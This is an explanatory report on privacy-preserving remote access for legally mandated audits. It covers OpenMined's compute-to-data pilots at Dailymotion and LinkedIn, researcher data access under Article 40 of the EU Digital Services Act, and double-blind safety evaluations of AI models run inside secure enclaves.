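# Privacy-preserving remote access for legally mandated audits of online platforms and AI models

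## How an auditor can get answers without receiving the data

Privacy-preserving remote access lets an outsider examine a company's data or software without receiving a copy of it. The outsider writes an analysis, which runs on the company's own computers, and only an approved result comes back. The method is relevant to regulators because some laws, such as Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, now give outsiders a right to look inside large online platforms. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, has proposed its tools for use under such laws. Here, "owner" means the company holding the data or model, and "auditor" means any outsider examining it, whether an academic, a private evaluator or a public body.

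### Why owners refuse

Auditors mostly ask about patterns, such as whether a chatbot becomes abusive in real use, whether some groups of users see fewer job advertisements than others, or whether a recommender system (the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees) promotes violent material. The evidence is in logs of what the system showed to whom, which the owner's staff can already consult. Outsiders have to trust the staff's account of which questions they investigated and what they found.

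Owners give three reasons for denying outsiders access. The records describe real people, who never agreed to let strangers read them. Every outside account on an internal system gives attackers another way in. And the data, the code and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are trade secrets. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) accepts all three as legitimate and lists others, including legal exposure, cost and public relations. Meanwhile, access has been shrinking. The UK report *Researchers access to information from regulated online services* (July 2025) describes fewer data tools, more legal risk for researchers who scrape web pages, and little trust between researchers and services.

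OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* (2023) explains that the older kinds of access all handle the conflict badly. An owner can publish the data or model, but confidentiality agreements then do little to control it. The owner can instead bring auditors on site. At the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a researcher with special sworn status enters without electronic devices, works at a secure computer and leaves without any results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and forwards the output. Or the owner can build an application programming interface (API), which accepts a fixed set of requests from outside programs. An API is cheap to run at scale, but each new kind of question needs new engineering, and a company that dislikes a question can cite the cost as a reason to refuse.

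### The copy problem and structured transparency

The refusals stem from what OpenMined calls the copy problem. Under the definition in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually nothing technical stops them from passing it on. Bundling makes this worse, because the fact someone wants tends to come with others they have no business knowing. For example, a driver's licence shown to prove age also discloses height and eye colour.

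OpenMined replies that auditors need answers, which an owner can provide without handing over the underlying data. The Senate statement compares this to using a sniffer dog at a venue. A guard who searches every bag sees everything people carry, while the dog reveals only whether a bag contains drugs. With the right software, OpenMined argues, the owner only has to decide whether to answer a particular question, rather than whether to trust a researcher with sensitive data. The comparison makes the software seem a little safer than it is. A dog can answer only one question, but an auditor submits each question as a program, and a carelessly or dishonestly written program could return rows of raw data labelled as a statistic, so a person or some mechanism has to check it.

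Bluemke and colleagues call the general aim "structured transparency", which means allowing agreed uses of information while preventing all others. They divide it into five parts and match each with privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques for computing on information while limiting what anyone learns from it.

Input privacy means processing information without being able to read it. Secure multi-party computation does this by splitting each number into random-looking shares. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by OpenMined staff, gives a simple example in which a value x is split into three shares that add up to x modulo 2^64. Each share goes to a different server, and the servers combine the shares of many people and reveal only the total. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers, but takes much more computation.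 Federated learning trains a model where the data is already stored and sends back only updates to the model. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. It can issue an attestation, a hardware-signed certificate of which code is running inside.

Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from a result to the data. The main tool is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. The auditor also needs to verify that the data are what the owner claims (input verification) and that the owner ran the requested computation (output verification). Digital signatures help with this, as do zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as being over eighteen, without disclosing anything else. The last part, flow governance, concerns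 who may change the rules. Changes can require several parties to agree, much as a safe-deposit box with several keys opens only when all the holders agree.

The trials on platforms used very little of this technology. They relied on compute-to-data, in which the auditor sends code to run where the owner keeps the data and gets back only approved results. The trials used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python library for submitting, approving and running such code.

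### The Dailymotion pilot, step by step

The trials began with worries about extremist content. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, New Zealand and France then launched the Christchurch Call, a coalition whose members promised, among other things, to review how their algorithms might steer people towards such material. Researchers at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had been looking for a company willing to host a study of how recommender algorithms affect users. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter backed the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*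 (2022) describes as the kind of scheme these researchers had argued for.

By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four auditors, three in the US and one in the UK, had queried logs at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Twitter helped launch the initiative, but the published audits cover only Dailymotion and LinkedIn.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the Dailymotion pilot as OpenMined's simplest setup. The company first loaded about 10 million recommendation records onto a secure server. The records linked details of a video, such as its title and tags, to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The company also gave the auditors mock data with the same columns, so they could write and debug a program on their own machines without accessing the real records.

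The auditors then sent Dailymotion a proposal containing their code and an explanation of how it would test whether the company's algorithms amplify suggestive videos. In PySyft, an auditor packages the analysis as a function and ties it to one named dataset; the version in OpenMined's tutorial can be used only once. Approval therefore covers one program on one dataset, and a different program needs a new request. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query by hand.

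A reviewer can first run the submitted function on the mock data to see what kind of output it returns. In the tutorial, the owner then runs it on the real data, looks at the result, and accepts the request by putting the result on the server, where the auditor can download it. One drawback is that the owner can see an unwelcome result before deciding whether to release it.

Dailymotion let the code run. Beers and Toner add that the parties avoided the extensive legal review such work would otherwise have needed, because the auditors never held the data. They report the reassuring result that the algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues give a fuller and less simple account. Dailymotion's main algorithm, with 77% of traffic, promoted videos across the whole range of suggestiveness. Its other two handled only videos that scored below 0.5, which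 looks like deliberate separation, perhaps to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with regulation. The main algorithm also concentrated its recommendations heavily, giving 75% of them to a tenth of the videos. Its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one video gets everything, was 0.68.

None of this contradicts Beers and Toner. But the audit relied on Dailymotion's internal suggestiveness score, which combined signals for violence and sexual content, so it would have missed any kind of harmful video that the score did not detect.

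Accounts also differ on how the results were protected. The UK entry, which OpenMined wrote, describes differential privacy as a requirement for every result. In a later and more specific paper, Wagh and colleagues write that LinkedIn required differential privacy while Dailymotion opted for manual approval, which by their account made a person reading code the main safeguard at Dailymotion. They also mention a differentially private calculation of the Gini figures.

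### The LinkedIn pilot

LinkedIn offered more data and relied more on automatic protection. OpenDP, a project that builds open-source tools for differential privacy, describes a table of about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the auditors to write their queries with OpenDP's library and gave each auditor a privacy budget, which limits total disclosure and is partly used up by each query. PySyft enforced the budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that uses differential privacy to give marketers noisy statistics about members under a strict budget.

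The auditors asked how viewing activity varied across 18 industry categories and whether the choice of algorithm affected how job advertisements were served. Wagh and colleagues report that technology, finance and law were over-represented two- to threefold relative to US employment figures, while manual work was under-represented. Their claim that this proves the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias is hard to accept, because they compare posts on LinkedIn with jobs in the American economy. A network for office professionals would probably show the same skew without a ranking algorithm.

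LinkedIn's Gini coefficients bear more directly on the ranking. They were 0.31 for its AI ranker and 0.28 for its traditional ranker, each give or take 0.02. Those margins overlap, so the audit found no clear difference between the two. The summary in OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion does. However, LinkedIn's table held only the top post of each session, and the two platforms' figures may not measure the same thing. The table also cannot show which posts the ranker pushed down.

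Most of this evidence comes from OpenMined, which makes the tool. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the initiative's technical report, and the 2025 paper lists all four under OpenMined's affiliation. The pilots are decent evidence that the software runs on production data, but weak evidence of how well it serves an auditor the data's owner doesn't want.

### What the noise costs

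Differential privacy has a price, and a little arithmetic shows who pays it. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person is missing from the second. A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr(M(D') \in S)$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% likelier.

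For a count, the standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. The distribution's scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count and ε is the privacy parameter. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The noise is equally large whatever the count, so the relative error is greatest for small groups. A standard deviation of 14 is a negligible 0.14% of a count of 10,000, but 28% of a count of 50.

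In a footnote to the *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, OpenMined acknowledges that differential privacy can work poorly when a platform has few users, but notes that the most influential systems have immense numbers of them. A large user base does not help an auditor who is studying a small group on the platform, such as the speakers of a minority language or the teenagers of one town, because the difficulty depends on the number of people in the group.

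The privacy loss from each query also adds up. Under the simplest accounting rule, ten queries at ε = 0.1 use up a total of 1, so an auditor with a budget of 1 who wastes six of them on faulty code has four left. Mock data are supposed to prevent such waste, and Wagh and colleagues say that the LinkedIn study would have been impossible without them. But LinkedIn's mock data were smaller than the production data and followed a neat bell curve, without the production data's long tails and many outliers, so the auditors had to learn the real distribution through repeated requests.

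All these figures hold only if each person contributes one row. Each row in LinkedIn's data was a session, and someone who opens the site every day could generate hundreds in a year. If one person can contribute as many as 20 rows to a count, Δ becomes 20 and the standard deviation rises to about 283.

| True count | Typical error, at most 1 row per person | Typical error, up to 20 rows per person |
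|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 2.8% | 57% |
| 50 | 28% | 566% |

An owner can cap the number of rows it counts for each person. This limits the noise but discards some of the activity of the heaviest users, who may be the people a study of harm is about. Or it can protect single rows instead of people. The noise then stays at 14, but someone with 20 rows gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 2, under which their presence could make a result more than seven times as likely. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, describes two compromises used in practice. LinkedIn's marketing system protects each user's contributions one month at a time, and one data release gave 99% of users a fixed guarantee and the most active 1% less protection.

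### From working software to legal compulsion

Beers and Toner, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draw a political conclusion from the pilots. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Outsiders need to examine consequential AI systems, and owners have resisted because of legitimate concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property.
2. PETs now let outsiders get answers without compromising any of these.
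3. Owners can therefore no longer treat those concerns as conclusive grounds for refusal.
4. Some owners will refuse all the same.
5. So lawmakers can turn to the legal side, protecting auditors from account suspensions and reprisals and compelling access to important research where an owner declines.

The paper's example for the last step is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US law that would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

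Premise 1 depends on the owners' stated objections being their real ones. OpenMined's list of owners' worries includes public relations, which the software can't address, because an embarrassing statistic is just as embarrassing when nobody has seen the raw records. This strengthens the case for legal compulsion, since better privacy technology will not persuade an owner whose real objection is to the answer.

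Premise 2 is shakier, partly for practical reasons. When OpenMined wrote its entry for the UK portfolio, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. More importantly, differential privacy protects people but does little for trade secrets. The added noise leaves a company-wide figure, such as the share of traffic that one algorithm handles, almost unchanged. Dailymotion's secrets were guarded by an employee who read each request and could refuse it. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every deployment so far the owner could approve or deny every question, so they want legislation as a backstop. But the veto was also part of the protection. A law that removes it has to give someone else the job of reading code and spotting trade secrets, and Bluemke and colleagues warn that an overseer who sees everything becomes one more party who could misuse it.

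The owners chose the datasets, too. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest setup requires the auditor to trust that the owner has not faked, swapped or altered the data it loads. Its more elaborate designs, some of which use secure enclaves, are meant to reduce that trust. Even proof that a table is genuine would not show what the owner left out of it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) had the same difficulty with code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They traced the recommender software that X, formerly Twitter, had voluntarily published, and found 13 points where they could trace the code no further because the live system depends on models, services, label lists or settings missing from the release.

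## Researcher access to platform data under Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

In the pilots, the owner could refuse any question. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives much of that power to regulators. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, those that at least 45 million people in the EU, a tenth of the population, use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn among the companies covered. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) in August 2026. LinkedIn, which joined the pilots by choice, can therefore also receive a demand it must answer.

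### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which might offer a searchable content library or an API. This right of access matters because platforms had been closing tools they had offered voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024.

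Public posts don't show who saw them or why, so researchers studying those questions need non-public data, which Article 40(4) covers. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, give examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, changelogs of moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, or platforms' measures against them. Someone whom a regulator approves for one such project is called a "vetted researcher".

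### From application to access

The regulation took effect on 29 October 2025. Each EU country has a regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, that applies it.

1. The researchers apply through an online portal. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish coordinator, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They also have to explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country for a first assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most of the platforms, that country is Ireland.
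2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days either to send the platform a reasoned request, which is the formal demand for specified data, or to tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The reasoned request fixes the dates on which access starts and ends. It also sets the access modalities, meaning the technical, legal and organisational conditions. The coordinator publishes an overview in the portal.
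4. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request on either of two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information.
5. A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's answer has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If it agrees, the two have 20 working days from the proposal to choose a mediator and begin, and the talks can last at most 40 more. If they fail, the coordinator's decision stands.
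6. The platform gives access, along with the codebooks, changelogs and other documents that the researchers need to understand the data.

The time limits for the first decision and for mediation total 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the amendment stage, extensions or lawsuits. Either side can go to court at any point in the mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by an Irish law firm, adds that a platform which thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request itself in Ireland, within tight deadlines. The European Commission's 2024 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…*, would have made the first decision much quicker, giving coordinators 21 working days once an application was complete.

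### Secure processing environments

Dailymotion and LinkedIn chose their own safeguards, but under Article 9 of the regulation the coordinator chooses them. Platforms have to publish the conditions they would suggest for each kind of data, but the coordinator does not have to follow them. According to Recital 17, the platform can send the data to the researchers, or it can place the data in a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where researchers work on the data without taking it away. It can also set up some other arrangement.

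A coordinator that opts for a secure processing environment has to obtain documents showing that the operator:

- sets access conditions that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing data without authorisation;
- gives researchers individual accounts that open only the data covered by the request;
- keeps logs that identify users, for long enough to audit everything done in the environment;
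- provides enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether these measures work.

These conditions mostly concern who can access the data and what they can take out. None explicitly requires a check on whether a permitted result reveals something about an individual, the problem differential privacy addresses. The conditions also seem to be written for researchers who log in and look at the data. Compute-to-data as OpenMined practises it is stricter, since the auditor sees only mock data and approved results. A coordinator could probably still prescribe compute-to-data, either as a strict secure processing environment or under the heading of other arrangements.

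Privacy technology becomes legally useful when a platform objects to giving access. Under recital 21, commercial considerations are a ground for changing the means of access, possibly by adding security and confidentiality requirements, but not for refusing access automatically. Similarly, when a platform alleges a vulnerability, Article 12 requires the coordinator to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen access modalities already reduce it.

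A platform may object that a competitor could reconstruct its ranking system from its logs of who saw what. This objection has some force if researchers will download the logs, but much less if the logs stay on the platform's servers and only reviewed totals leave. Beers and Toner draw a similar argument from the pilots, and a regulator now judges it case by case. The argument won't always favour the researcher, because a platform can also cite recital 21 to ask for tighter conditions.

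### OpenMined's two submissions

In its *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access*, OpenMined repeated to the Commission its case for giving researchers answers instead of copies of data. It argued that researchers want to know whether the ranking of tweets is biased by race or gender, and have no use for a billion tweets.

The feedback's practical complaint was that the portal, as OpenMined understood the draft, would hold copies of the platforms' data. OpenMined said this would make the portal a "gargantuan data repository" that needed as much storage as all the platforms combined and dozens of engineers to rebuild each company's systems. OpenMined instead proposed a "thin orchestration layer" to coordinate work on the data without moving it.

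The draft doesn't support that reading. Under Article 3, the portal is for managing applications and exchanging information about them. Article 5 limits the personal data in the portal to registration details, application papers and logs of what passes through it. The platforms' datasets go elsewhere. Recital 16 of the draft also allows for a secure environment run by the platform itself, so the draft doesn't depend on another party holding copies. OpenMined may have been misled by the opening of Article 5, which refers to the "transmission, storage and other processing of personal data" in the portal and which its feedback echoes. Recital 3 of the European Commission's final regulation makes this explicit, adding that the portal "should not be considered as one of the access modalities".

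The portal is therefore already fairly minimal, but it carries forms and messages, whereas OpenMined wanted a layer that could connect to the platforms' systems. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes from a September 2026 keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that anyone comparing several platforms has to file a separate application for each. A shared layer would not remove the separate legal decisions, but it could let researchers run the same program at each platform once the coordinators had approved it.

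OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO*, a post published between October 2025 and March 2026, responds to a guide by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). EDMO found that platforms rarely deny researchers access outright, but instead give it late, with too many restrictions, or in formats that cannot support proper measurement. OpenMined calls this "non-compliance by friction" and wants regulators to treat delayed, undocumented or unusable access as a breach. It also wants compute-to-data to be the default wherever research needs more than surface data, with automatic checks on results, minimum group sizes and signed records of what ran. OpenMined thinks none of this needs new legislation.

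The regulation mostly supports OpenMined's argument about friction. A reasoned request sets a date for access, so a late platform is visibly in breach, and Article 15 requires platforms to supply documentation. It will be harder to establish whether access is "unusable". The text gives less support to OpenMined's proposal for a default, because recital 17 calls for a case-by-case assessment. OpenMined would also apply the default to Article 40(12), but that paragraph covers only public data, which excludes logs of what people saw. The wording also does not support the post's suggestion that regulators test compliance against the "state of the art". The draft called for secure environments in line with "the latest technological developments", but the Commission changed this to "the most appropriate technology" in the final version.

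### What researchers could lose

Some researchers need the data itself rather than summary statistics. A scholar studying how harassers phrase their threats, for example, has to read the messages. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by narrowing the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets, which fit badly with qualitative research. OpenMined's slogan about answers could make this worse, since platforms could cite it as a respectable reason to offer only totals. However, one project can combine several kinds of access. A coordinator could let researchers read a small sample in a secure environment and run code over the full logs without seeing them.

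Exploratory work is difficult even for quantitative researchers. Applicants must describe the data they want before seeing any of it. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Bruns reports that Weller finds these underdeveloped and highly superficial. If every program needs its own approval, each surprise in the data requires another round of review. Mock data will not reveal such surprises in advance, as the LinkedIn auditors found. Automatic checks on results would speed up repeated queries, though a privacy budget would still limit how many a researcher could run. For open-ended work, a secure environment where researchers can explore the data seems better than strict compute-to-data.

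Another worry is that if the platform runs the environment, its staff can see from the logs what the researchers are looking for and prepare a response before the study appears. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary from late 2025, warns of the persistence of "independence by permission", in which researchers work on terms the industry allows. The regulation permits a third party to run the environment instead, but the platform then has to send its data to that party, which creates the extra copy that OpenMined wants to avoid. Secure enclaves might make this choice easier by hiding the researchers' queries from the machine's owner, but the regulation doesn't require them.

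The rules are more protective about tools. Under Article 15(3), a platform may not restrict standard analytical tools in ways that may hinder the research, unless the reasoned request explicitly mentions the restriction. If a study fell under Article 40(4), for example, LinkedIn might need the coordinator's agreement to require OpenDP's library. For personal data, Article 15(4) rules out any conditions on processing beyond those in the request. A platform could still approve every program by hand, as Dailymotion did, but apparently only if it persuaded the coordinator to write that condition into the request.

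If the coordinator leaves out the owner's veto, the regulation provides no standing reviewer to check individual programs in the owner's place, though the coordinator may consult independent experts on access modalities before issuing a request. Recital 29 also envisages researchers combining platform data with data from other sources. Under compute-to-data, they can do this only if they can send the outside data in with their code.

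Arrangements of this kind do not show that the data is complete, and the signed records that OpenMined proposes would not either. Researchers can look for gaps by comparing the data with other evidence. Weller recommends combining access under the Act with scraping and with data donations, in which users hand over their own records. If volunteers' histories contain videos that are missing from the platform's log of what they watched, the log is incomplete. This method detects only omissions that affect the volunteers. Regulators have their own right to platform data under Article 40 and could compare a sample of the data with the original logs.

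### Where vetted access stood in late 2026

Almost all of this was still untested by autumn 2026. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Matheson wrote in the first half of the year that the Irish coordinator had yet to issue a reasoned request and had reportedly rejected one application. In mid-September, Bruns reported from a talk by Weller that coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and had not approved any applications for non-public data.

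Access modalities take effect only through a reasoned request. Because no applications had been approved by mid-September, no secure processing environment was in use under Article 40(4), and no coordinator had prescribed compute-to-data in one. The friction at this stage came largely from the coordinators' vetting, although OpenMined's complaint about friction is aimed at platforms. An application filed on the day the regulation took effect would have reached the 80-day limit in late February, and the coordinators were still vetting applicants more than six months after that.

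Compute-to-data might help with that. Applicants must submit data management plans and data protection assessments and meet information security standards, and a researcher who never holds the data should have less to prove. The coordinator would have to examine the platform's system instead, but one examination could serve many projects. This is a better practical argument for OpenMined's approach than the one about the portal, though it remains a guess until a coordinator tries the approach.

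Enforcement is further along for public data. The coordinators handle applications, but the Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 it had opened several proceedings over researchers' access to public data, accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and issued its first non-compliance decision and fine, against X. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July. These cases show that the Commission will act on researcher access, but a dispute over trade secrets in non-public logs would be harder to decide. The Brussels Times's *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December to help evaluate the whole Act.

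The closest American counterpart is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The version that senators introduced in 2023 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Beers and Toner still described the act as a proposal later that year.

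## Testing an AI model while each side keeps its secrets

In the platform pilots, only the owner had secrets to protect. The auditors could let Dailymotion's staff read all their code, because reading it didn't change the logs. But a safety test for a chatbot is largely a list of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the list loses much of its value once the developer has seen it.

### Why both sides need secrecy

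A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without being any safer. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident when test questions end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. An auditor who tests a model through its API sends every question to the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the auditor has to trust that promise.

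Some test questions are also dangerous to disclose. A government's test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon may contain knowledge that the government wants few people to have. Beers and Toner add that private audit firms could want to keep their prompts secret as intellectual property.

The auditor could instead run the model on its own machines, which works for models whose weights anyone can download. But a company that sells access to its model has spent a great deal of money on the weights, and a thief could use them without the company's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights just to let the evaluator keep a benchmark secret.

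A double-blind evaluation is meant to avoid this choice. The model's weights and the auditor's questions both go into a secure enclave, which hides the weights from the auditor, the questions from the developer, and both from the machine's operator.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets at once

The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected its own machine's memory would find only scrambled data.

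Attestation lets outsiders check what software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and the auditor compares them with the expected values. The auditor also supplies a random number for the chip to include, which proves that the report is new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated. This ties the encrypted connection to that enclave, so nobody can show the auditor one machine's report and collect the data on another.

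A matching hash means little unless someone knows what the software does. Ideally, all the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it from the source code and get an identical file. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, an auditor can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software.

This setup protects one customer from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues explain how to protect two customers from each other, starting with the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their balances. Both people read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running that program, and then send in their balances.

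This solution depends on both sides reading all the code, but in an AI test some of the code is secret too. The software that runs a model may contain trade secrets, and an auditor may want to hide its grading method. Even a secret program, however, consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The proposed answer is to let each side black out parts of its code, then use a tool called syft-restrict to certify that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The result still has to leave the enclave, so both sides need to agree on what it may contain.

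Put together, a test goes like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree to work together. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed report and checks the hashes.
3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or questions for the other to write code against.
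4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the test code. Everything travels over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves or rejects it. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen, and shuts down.

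### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used public stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection.

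Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. People spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, waiting for the computers. Beers and Toner give a looser figure for the running time, under two hours. The computing was quick by either account, but five questions to a tiny model are a light load for an H100. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also list the time each organisation needed for internal approvals as something to measure, but give no figure. Those approvals would probably take far longer than the call if the model were valuable.

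Neither side's secrecy was complete. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would object to exposing the architecture of its own model. Participants also found the technical detail difficult and asked for something like the padlock icon that marks a secure website. OpenMined treats the 2024 trial as a rehearsal. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the central milestone as two organisations protecting material that is actually confidential, which the trial did not do.

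### The Gemini pilots

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how two auditors tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite against confidential questions from outside the company. Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026.

One auditor was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an unusually action-oriented think tank that does not exactly aim to be the auditor itself. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate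 speech, self-harm and violent crime. The other auditor, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, brought its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The model ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff graded them. So in this test AVERI received the full answers, although the general design sends the evaluator only aggregate scores. This revealed little that Google needed to keep secret, because anyone who uses the model sees its answers.

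The technical report by Trask and colleagues contains no scores, prompt count or cost figures. It supports the claim that two organisations with real secrets managed to run a test together, but provides no evidence of how safe Gemini is. It is also the participants' own account. Half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the first author lists both Google and OpenMined, though staff of both auditors are authors too.

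The report's figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the pilots. Independent work also suggests that the overhead is small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports that an enclave added just under 1% to the response time of a mid-sized model given long inputs. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck was human, because legal agreements and code review took so much coordination.

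The partners somewhat overstate the model's standing when they call it "frontier-class". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was more than a year old when the pilots were announced, and Google had already released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The tested model also fitted on one graphics processor. The largest models need many, so an enclave for them would have to cover a whole cluster, including the connections between processors. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of traffic over those connections could reveal something about the model. The partners plan to test on a cluster next.

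### What the auditors had to take on trust

The technical report qualifies Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Gemini's software includes proprietary components, and rewriting them with only open-source parts would have been too much work for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect some of the code that handled its prompts or check that code against the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

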